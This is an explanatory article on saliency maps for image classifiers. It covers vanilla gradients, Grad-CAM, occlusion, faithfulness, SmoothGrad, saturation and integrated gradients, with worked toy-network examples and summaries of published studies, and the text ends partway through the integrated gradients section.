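# Vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM: how two saliency methods score the parts of an image

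## Image classifiers, gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, which might include "greyhound" and "soup bowl". Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers which part of a picture produced a given answer. A saliency map is an attempt to identify that part. It is a grid of numbers that score how important each pixel or region of the picture is to the classifier's output, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the picture.

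Two of the best-known ways to compute a saliency map are the vanilla gradient (2013), which differentiates a class's score with respect to every pixel, and Grad-CAM (2017), which uses gradients to weight grids of numbers from deep inside the network. Both are still in use, and Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model according to its preface, teaches students to build them from scratch. Grad-CAM is used far more in applied work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of 32 studies, found Grad-CAM or a close relative in 21 of them and pixel-gradient methods in four. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 recorded uses of an explanation method. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) attributes Grad-CAM's popularity to its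 simplicity, the range of networks it fits, and its being class-discriminative, meaning that the map changes to the right region when someone asks about a different class.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a set of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, a grey pixel holds a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour pixel holds three such values, for red, green and blue. A colour image 224 pixels on a side therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes an input of this size. It is old but has standard parts, and was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection.

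It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image network whose early layers apply the same small filters at every position. A filter in its first layer is a block of 147 weights, 7 pixels wide, 7 high and 3 colours deep. The network lays this block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. The grid of sums that one filter produces from an image is called a feature map. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 feature maps, and one of them might have high values wherever the photograph contains a vertical edge.

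Each response next goes through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 window, which here shrinks the maps to 55 by 55.

Four more convolutional layers work in much the same way, but on feature maps instead of pixels. Zeiler and Fergus examined what activated the filters in each layer and found corners and edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and entire objects in layer 5. The grids also get coarser, and the last convolutional layer outputs 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6 cells. These maps still keep the photograph's layout, which Grad-CAM depends on, so a cell at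 the top left responds to the top left of the photograph.

The layout disappears in the next step. The network strings the 6 × 6 × 256 values into a list of 9,216 and passes them through fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. At the end stands one raw number per class, the class score or logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns all the class scores into probabilities that sum to one:

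$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. Three classes with scores of 2.4, 1.0 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07.

Softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. If the second class's score drops from 1.0 to 0, the probability of the first class rises from 0.75 to 0.85 even though its own score hasn't changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, encountered this problem when they searched for artificial images that a network would assign strongly to a class. Maximizing the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores, so they maximized the class score instead. Their saliency maps also use the class score.

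### Derivatives and the backward pass

A derivative is the change in an output divided by the small change in an input that caused it. For example, suppose a toy network has two pixels, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, one hidden value, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, and one class score, $S = 3h$. Then $h$ is 0.8 and $S$ is 2.4. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $S$ by 0.06, to 2.46, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 instead lowers $S$ by 0.03, to 2.37, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is −3. The gradient is the list of all the derivatives, (6, −3).

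The chain rule gives the same numbers without any nudging, by multiplying the rates along the path from pixel to score. Here the rates are 2 for the step into the ReLU, 1 for the ReLU itself (its rate is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one) and 3 for the last step, so the overall rate is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. If several paths connect a pixel to the score, the chain rule adds their products.

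A real image has far too many pixels and paths to go through one by one. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. The network first processes the image as usual and stores its intermediate values. The computation then starts from the class score and moves back a layer at a time. At each layer, it uses the rates just found for the layer above to calculate how fast the score changes with that layer's values, so work common to many paths is done only once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of such procedures, compares this with the forward alternative, which carries the derivative for one input at a time through the whole calculation. For a single output, one backward pass replaces as many forward passes as there are inputs, which is 150,528 for the 224-pixel image. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the full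 gradient often takes about four to five times as much computation as the output alone. Backpropagation also needs memory for the stored values. Nudging is still used to check the code, and in a small example of Birchfield's the two ways of getting a gradient agreed to within about a billionth.

The backward pass computes derivatives layer by layer. Grad-CAM uses the derivatives of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps, so the pass can stop at that layer. For the vanilla gradient, it continues to the pixels.

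Most people know backpropagation from training, where it computes a different derivative. Training holds the image and its label fixed and differentiates a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks, with respect to the weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Explanation holds the weights fixed and differentiates the class score with respect to the image, without changing either. In the toy network, the derivative of $S$ with respect to the first weight (the 2) is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in that weight, while the 6 measures how it would respond to a small change in the image. Even good textbooks can confuse the two derivatives. The online chapter *Saliency Maps* at one point describes the vanilla gradient as the gradient of the loss, then gives a formula that correctly uses the class score.

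### Scores for every pixel, or a set of pixels

Each saliency map is specific to one image and one class. A photograph of a dog with a ball has one map for "Pomeranian" and another for "tennis ball". A map's values are continuous, so they rank all parts of the image from most to least important.

Some explanations return only a set of pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) look for a minimal sufficient set, which is a smallest group of pixels that keeps the classifier's top class the same when all the other pixels are replaced with a fixed baseline value. Finding an exactly minimal set takes too much computation, so their tool finds an approximate one. Across 15 ImageNet classifiers, the average set covered about 5% to 25% of the image, depending on the model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026)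 also defines a stricter "complete" explanation, whose pixels must be both necessary and sufficient.

Anyone can check whether a set like this is sufficient by running the classifier on those pixels alone. But the set doesn't rank its pixels, and a pixel outside it may still be relevant, since one image can contain several sufficient sets. Scores are easy to turn into a set. Kelly and colleagues' tool does this by ranking the pixels, then adding them in order until the classifier returns the original class. But someone who has only the finished set cannot recover the ranking.

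### Differentiating and hiding

The two basic ways to get the scores are differentiation, as above, and occlusion, which means hiding a region and measuring how far the class score falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class, rather than the raw score, at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer switched to "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to some lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore may not have much effect on the final score.

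The two approaches can give different results in the toy network, where hiding a pixel means setting it to zero. With $x_1$ hidden, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.2, so the ReLU returns zero and the score falls by the full 2.4. The derivative of 6 predicts a fall of 6 × 0.5 = 3. That derivative is correct at the starting point, but the slope becomes zero once the sum inside the ReLU turns negative. With $x_2$ hidden, the score rises by 0.6, exactly as the derivative predicts.

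Occlusion runs the classifier once for every position of the square, and someone has to choose the square's size and colour. But it needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a query-only model, where people can see the outputs but not the weights, activations or gradients. Neither the vanilla gradient nor Grad-CAM can run directly on such a model.

The two kinds of map also have different units, since one measures a slope and the other a drop in score, so comparing them value by value makes little sense. Spearman rank correlation instead replaces the values in each map with their ranks (largest, second largest and so on) and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 1 when the regions have the same order in both maps, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders have no consistent relation.

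### Faithfulness

Two saliency maps can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the classifier. A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. The usual reference for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, is a language-processing paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

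It is easy to confuse the two. *Saliency Maps* shows an example in which a network labelled a photograph of a dog with a book "greyhound". Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book, and the chapter first says that this makes no sense. That is a judgement of plausibility. The map may be bad, or the network may really have used the book, and as the chapter later acknowledges, nobody has a correct answer to compare the map with.

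How well a map locates the object is a separate question from how faithful it is to the network. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained one network to classify brain tumours in MRI slices and a second that was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The added training moved the maps towards the tumours. The hottest pixel fell inside the radiologists' outline in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of total heat inside the outline rose from 11% to 18%. Of three measures of faithfulness, which hide or restore regions in the order the map ranks them, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, so the sizes of the changes mean little. Earlier work had also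 shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a map concentrated on the tumour could be misleading.

When we don't know which parts of an image a network uses, one way to test a saliency method is to plant a feature for the network to learn. Birchfield added a white 5-by-5 square to the corner of every automobile picture in a small training set of cats and automobiles. The resulting network scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% without it, so it clearly relied on the corner. On images with the square, the vanilla gradient peaked inside that corner 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%, while both figures were zero for a network that had never trained on the square. On test images without the square, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the vanilla gradient. Birchfield considers this an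 advantage of Grad-CAM, as evidence that it detects the network's reliance on the corner even when the square is absent. But someone who didn't know about the square couldn't interpret the heatmap this way, because it would seem to highlight an ordinary patch of background.

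## The derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, 2013

The toy network with two pixels had a gradient of (6, −3), which is a vanilla gradient map. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues did the same calculation on photographs to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class. Their network had been trained only on class labels, without object outlines. Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar derivative in 2010 to explain Bayesian classifiers.

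### From a linear model to a deep network

The argument for the method begins with a classifier simple enough to read directly. A linear model multiplies every number in the image by a weight and adds up the products:

$$S_c(I) = w_1 I_1 + w_2 I_2 + \dots + w_n I_n + b$$

Here $I_1$ to $I_n$ are the pixel values and $b$ is a constant. If a pixel has a weight of 5, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, while a weight of −5 lowers the score by the same amount. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of the weight, ignoring its sign, as the importance of the pixel. The weights don't depend on the image, so in a linear model a pixel has the same importance in every image.

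A deep network has no such list of weights, because its score is a highly non-linear function of the image. But close to one particular image $I_0$, a linear function can stand in for it, just as a tangent line can stand in for a short stretch of a curve. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

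The expression $w^T(I - I_0)$ multiplies each pixel's change by its derivative and adds up the results. Expanding $S_c(I_0) + w^T(I - I_0)$ gives $w^T I + b$, with $b = S_c(I_0) - w^T I_0$. This is the linear model again, with derivatives as the weights, so a larger derivative again means a more important pixel. Unlike the weights of a linear model, these derivatives apply only near $I_0$ and differ for other images.

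Simonyan and colleagues also explain the map without using a linear model. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expect these pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about trained networks, since the mathematics also allows a network to be most sensitive to a patch of background.

### One backward pass

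The backward pass starts at the chosen class score, with a rate of 1 for that score and 0 for all the others, and moves towards the pixels. In a convolutional layer, it applies the same filters, flipped. At a ReLU, it keeps the rate wherever the input was positive in the forward pass and sets it to zero elsewhere. In each max-pooling window, it sends the whole rate to the position that held the largest value, because small changes at the other positions wouldn't have altered the output.

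These rules are nearly the same as those of the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to see which patterns activated their filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the two differ only at the ReLU, where the deconvolutional network zeroes values based on the sign of the backward signal instead of the sign of the ReLU's input in the forward pass.

For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, the pass ends with 150,528 derivatives, three for each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three:

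$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $k$ is its colour. The result is a grid of 50,176 scores. A map for a different class needs another backward pass, starting from that class's score.

The network had five convolutional layers and was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Each map in the paper is the average of ten maps, one for each of ten cropped or mirrored versions of the photograph, so it is smoother than a map from a single pass.

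### A worked example

Take a network with three grey pixels and the class score

$$S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3)$$

For the image (1, 0.5, 0.2), the sum inside the left ReLU is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the one inside the right ReLU is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Both are positive, so both ReLUs pass their input on unchanged, and the score is 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.4. The derivatives are:

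- for $x_1$, which appears only on the left, 3 × 1 = 3
- for $x_2$, which appears on both sides, 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4
- for $x_3$, which appears only on the right and with a minus sign, −2 × (−1) = 2

The gradient is (3, 4, 2), so the map ranks $x_2$ highest.

Brightening only $x_3$ changes the image to (1, 0.5, 0.8). The sum inside the right ReLU is now −0.3, so that ReLU returns zero and its term drops out. The score is 3, and the gradient is (3, 6, 0). The derivative for $x_2$ has risen from 4 to 6, although $x_2$ has not changed, because the path through the right ReLU used to contribute −2 to that derivative and now contributes 0.

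The network and its weights are the same in both cases. Its ReLUs divide the possible images into zones, and the score is linear within each zone. In the first image's zone it is $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 2x_3 - 3$, and in the second's it is $3x_1 + 6x_2 - 3$. A vanilla gradient map lists the weights for the image's zone but does not show where that zone ends. As $x_3$ rises from 0.2, the score climbs at a rate of 2 until $x_3$ reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. Extending the first gradient to $x_3 = 0.8$ would therefore predict a score of 3.6 instead of 3.

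### Sensitivity and contribution

A number in the map is a sensitivity to a very small change in one pixel. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a university lecture, point out that this need not have much to do with what happens when someone removes the input. The three-pixel network shows the difference. For the image (1, 0.5, 0.2), with removal meaning that the pixel becomes zero:

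| Pixel | Value | Derivative | Derivative × value | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| $x_3$ | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The score is most sensitive to $x_2$, but it falls most when $x_1$ is set to zero. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value ranks the pixels correctly here, because the product estimates the effect of setting the pixel to zero. The estimate for $x_2$ is too low because the right-hand ReLU switches off before $x_2$ reaches zero.

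Even a linear model therefore allows two meanings of "important". Simonyan and colleagues use the weight. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues note in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the weight times the pixel's value makes more sense if importance means a contribution to the total score. But unlike the plain derivative, this product is always 0 for a pixel whose value is 0. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

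Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, explain the distinction using a picture of a car. Derivatives show which changes would make the picture more or less like a car to the network, not which parts of the picture support that classification. To test how much this matters in practice, they replaced small squares of a photograph with random values, in the order given by a map, and recorded how far the class score fell. They replaced up to 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 photographs from each of several collections. With a scene classifier trained on the MIT Places collection, the gradient order did clearly better than a random order on other MIT Places photographs, at least for the early squares. On SUN397, a different collection of scenes, it did worse than random.

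Samek and colleagues attribute the SUN397 result to the photographs being unlike those the network had trained on, so training had done little to shape the gradients for them. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't quite suit gradients, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny step in a specific direction, while the test overwrites whole squares with noise. The result shows that using a vanilla gradient map to find the regions the network can't do without may work no better than chance, but the derivatives could still be correct.

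### Signed or absolute values

Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative, which discards its sign. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score, and a negative one means that darkening it would, but the map shows both the same way. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) left the method out of its comparisons because such a map can't separate positive from negative evidence.

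Keeping the sign doesn't fully solve this, because evidence for a class can have positive or negative derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball. A white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although the ball is the evidence for "ball" in both pictures. They found that whether it is better to keep the sign or take absolute values depends on the data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive derivative does indicate support for the class. On ImageNet, where objects come in any colour and lighting, absolute values gave clearer pictures, as judged by eye.

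A third option, used by Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) in *A matter of attitude*, is to draw one map of the positive derivatives and another of the negative ones. This also avoids a problem with single grey images of signed values, where a derivative of zero appears medium grey and looks moderately important. To compare their maps with the usual one, they blackened pixels in order of importance and tracked how often the network's answer stayed the same. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which is smaller when the answers change sooner. For a ResNet-18, a common CNN, with pre-trained weights, the area was 0.28 with the usual map and 0.21 with the positive map. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, it fell from 0.49 to 0.37. When they whitened pixels instead, the negative map did better than the usual one by similar amounts.

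This is good evidence that the sign carries information, but the test favours the signed maps. Blackening a pixel with a positive derivative lowers the score, at least at first, while blackening one with a negative derivative raises it. The usual map ranks both kinds near the top, so some of the changes cancel out. It can do worse on this test and still rank the pixels correctly by sensitivity, which is all that Simonyan and colleagues designed it to do.

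### Merging the colours

A colour pixel has three derivatives and the map has room for one number. Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 at one pixel, and 0.4 for every colour at another. The common rules give:

| Rule | (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean of magnitudes | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.55 | 0.69 |

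Simonyan and colleagues' rule, the largest magnitude, ranks the left-hand pixel first, while the other rules rank the right-hand one first. All the rules are valid, because each measures the class score's response to a different change. The largest magnitude is the fastest response to changing a single colour. The sum is the response to raising all three colours equally, which makes the pixel lighter without changing its tint much. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is the fastest response to any mixture of colour changes of a fixed total size.

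Llorente and colleagues concede that taking the maximum may seem arbitrary, but note that almost every later paper on saliency maps does so. Among the exceptions, Samek and colleagues used both the maximum and the Euclidean norm. *Pic2Spec* (2026), which predicts a cell's Raman spectrum (a chemical fingerprint obtained from scattered light) from an ordinary microscope image, averages absolute derivatives over the colours. It also extends the method beyond classifiers by differentiating the total predicted intensity in a chosen band of the spectrum instead of a class score.

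The result also depends on whether the signs are dropped before or after the addition. At the left-hand pixel, adding the magnitudes gives 0.8, while adding the signed values and then dropping the sign gives 0.2. The effect is limited with three colours but can be larger in hidden layers, which can have hundreds of feature maps. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) tested this on Grad-CAM by taking absolute values before summing over the feature maps. On pictures with objects of two classes, the altered maps highlighted both objects, whichever class the map was meant to explain.

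Another choice, how to convert the values to colours, affects only the display. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, almost everything else looks black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, so about 500 pixels in a map of 50,176 share the top colour. *Pic2Spec* instead stretches each map to run from 0 to 1. The brightest pixel in every map then has the value 1, even if the score was hardly sensitive to anything in the image, so comparing the brightness of two such maps is meaningless.

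### Why the class score and not the probability

Simonyan and colleagues had avoided the softmax probability for their artificial images because it also depends on the other classes' scores. When they tried maximising it anyway, the results were "not visually prominent". They give no separate argument for using the class score in saliency maps, but the reason partly carries over. The derivative of a softmax probability, which *Grad-CAM++* (2017) writes out for feature maps and which has the same form for pixels, is

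$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

The sum is the average of all the classes' derivatives, weighted by their probabilities. So the derivatives of every other class enter the map.

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, and the map is for the most probable one. If a pixel affects only the runner-up's score, at a rate of 1, the class-score map gives it 0, while the probability map gives it −0.75 × 0.18, or about −0.14. If another pixel raises all three scores at a rate of 2, the class-score map gives it 2 and the probability map gives it 0, because raising all the scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

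The class score is thus the right choice for finding out what moves the network's response to "greyhound". There is a good case for using the probability to find out why the network answered "greyhound" and not "whippet", since the answer depends on how the scores compare. Another weakness of the class score is that adding the same function of the image to every class score changes its gradients but not the probabilities, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) pointed out.

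Llorente and colleagues tried a compromise, an "active" map that still uses the class scores but keeps a pixel only if its derivative is larger for the predicted class than for any other. In the blackening test, this map beat the usual one but did slightly worse than the simple positive map. On ConvNeXt, its area was 0.39, against 0.37 for the positive map.

Definitions still differ on whether to differentiate the score or the probability. Covert and Lee use the probability, while *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, allows either. In a two-class network with a single output, the choice doesn't affect how the pixels rank. A sigmoid function converts the score into a probability $P$ between 0 and 1, and the derivative of $P$ is the derivative of the score multiplied by $P(1-P)$, which is the same for every pixel. In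 an exercise on his network of cats and automobiles, Birchfield asks students whether the map looks different when they differentiate the sigmoid instead of the score. Only the overall brightness changes, although rounding can become a problem when the network is nearly certain and $P(1-P)$ is close to zero.

### Finding objects with the maps

To show that the maps were useful, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, the annual ImageNet competition. An entry had to name the object in each photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. A guess counts only if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box enough, which usually means that the area the boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels square, a box 70 pixels square entirely inside it fails because the overlap is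 only 0.49.

A raw saliency map does badly under such a rule, because it may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. So Simonyan and colleagues used the map as a starting point for GraphCut, an existing method that divides a picture into foreground and background by colour. They sampled the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest. GraphCut then assigned every pixel to the foreground or background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes.

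The entry had a top-5 error of 46.4%, meaning that none of its five guesses was right for that share of the test images. The winner, which had trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the year before had also trained on boxes, using older methods, and had an error of 50.0%. Some of the 2013 entry's errors came from classification rather than from the maps. A guess with the wrong class is wrong wherever its box is, and on a separate set of validation images, the network left the correct class out of its top five 17.7% of the time.

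This was an impressive result in 2013 for a network trained without bounding boxes, but it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. Much of the result was due to GraphCut, which can turn a handful of well-placed pixels into a good outline even if the rest of the map is noise.

The more basic problem is that a map scores well on the localisation task if it finds the object, whether or not the network used it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a classifier for which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. It could identify every polar bear by detecting snow alone. A faithful map would then highlight the snow and fail the localisation test, while a misleading map that outlined the bear would pass. Samek and colleagues make the same point about context and add that a missing feature can also count as evidence. A 3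 differs from an 8 partly because it has no strokes on the left, and an outline of the 3 leaves out that empty area.

Real classifiers can also combine high accuracy with poor localisation. In the brain-tumour study of Akter and colleagues, both networks identified pituitary tumours correctly in over 94% of cases, yet the highest-scoring pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13%. We can't determine from a localisation score whether the maps missed what the networks were using or the networks were using something other than the tumour.

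## Noise and saturation in gradient maps, 2014 to 2017

Vanilla gradient maps of photographs have two well-known problems, noise and saturation. The noise appears as bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Saturation occurs when a pixel's effect on the class score levels off, which makes its derivative zero even if the pixel contributed a lot to the score. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers proposed several fixes for each problem.

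### Why similar images get different gradients

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the noise might be real, since a network could be sensitive to pixels scattered across an image, but they suspected another cause. They added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, then moved from the original to the noisy version in small steps and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image correctly, yet the derivatives for red, green and blue fluctuated sharply. Each derivative may be correct for its own image and still reveal little about the picture, because it holds only for very small changes to that image.

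ReLUs divide the possible images into zones, and the number of zones can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, so a small change to an image may cross many boundaries. At each boundary the score stays continuous, but its slope jumps.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017) studied these jumps to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. They built randomly weighted networks that took one number as input and gave one number as output, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They then computed the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

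Their proof treats the derivative as a sum over all the paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. Because the weights are random, the products for two different paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs can only be correlated through paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the ReLUs in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Of the ReLUs that one input turns on, the other input then turns on half. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths in common, and after $L$ layers the correlation between the two derivatives is

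$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

This is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in 16 million for 24.

Residual networks (ResNets) have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. With these connections and the usual normalisation, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer ResNet, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each layer's output to a tenth before adding the input.

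The proof covers only untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Two nearly identical photographs would also have far more active ReLUs in common than the proof assumes. However, they also measured the same pattern in CNNs on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Shattered gradients are therefore a plausible cause of noisy maps in trained classifiers, but nobody has derived the noise in a real map from this theorem.

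### SmoothGrad

If the gradient changes erratically from one image to the next, an average over many similar images should be more stable. SmoothGrad, the method Smilkov and colleagues proposed, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their gradients:

$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{g(x + e_1) + g(x + e_2) + \dots + g(x + e_n)}{n}$$

Here $g$ is the signed vanilla gradient. Each of $e_1$ to $e_n$ holds one random number per pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

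The three-pixel network from the previous section, $S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3)$, shows the effect. The images (1, 0.5, 0.49) and (1, 0.5, 0.51) are almost identical, but the right-hand ReLU is on for one and off for the other. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and a very large number of copies, the maps are:

| Image | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.49) | (3, 4, 2) | (3.00, 4.95, 1.04) |
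| (1, 0.5, 0.51) | (3, 6, 0) | (3.00, 5.03, 0.96) |

The right-hand ReLU is on in about 52% of the upper image's noisy copies and 48% of the lower image's, so SmoothGrad mixes the two zones' gradients in nearly the same proportions for both images.

Smilkov and colleagues set the noise level $\sigma$ as a percentage of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values. They found that 10% to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

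Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. For example, half the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black, with values absent from the network's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these samples add noise to the map, and estimates their proportion at up to 12.6%.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves on the vanilla gradient was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found that SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This tests whether the maps look plausible to a person, not whether they are faithful to the model's computation. Smilkov and colleagues offered their explanation of the noise as a conjecture and accepted that the sharpening might have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

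### A zero derivative for an input that matters

Averaging over nearby images does little about saturation if the score is flat throughout the neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 0$ the ReLU returns 1 and the output is 0. As $x$ rises to 1, the output also rises to 1. Beyond that point the ReLU returns 0 and the output stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same could happen in a photograph where a dog's ear is already so distinct that making it slightly clearer no longer raises the score for "dog".

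Multiplying the gradient by the input, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) recommends over the plain gradient, doesn't help here, because a gradient of 0 times an input of 2 is still 0. The product does make maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can leave an edge in the product even when the derivatives have none.

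*Not Just a Black Box* also introduced DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje developed further in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). DeepLIFT compares every value inside the network with its value at a reference input. In the example, moving from a reference of $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 1/2, instead of the slope of 0 that backpropagation would use, so $x$ gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1. The method needs only one backward pass. But Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function and get different DeepLIFT scores, so the scores can depend on how a network is built.

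### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, keeps ordinary gradients but collects them along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average derivative along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

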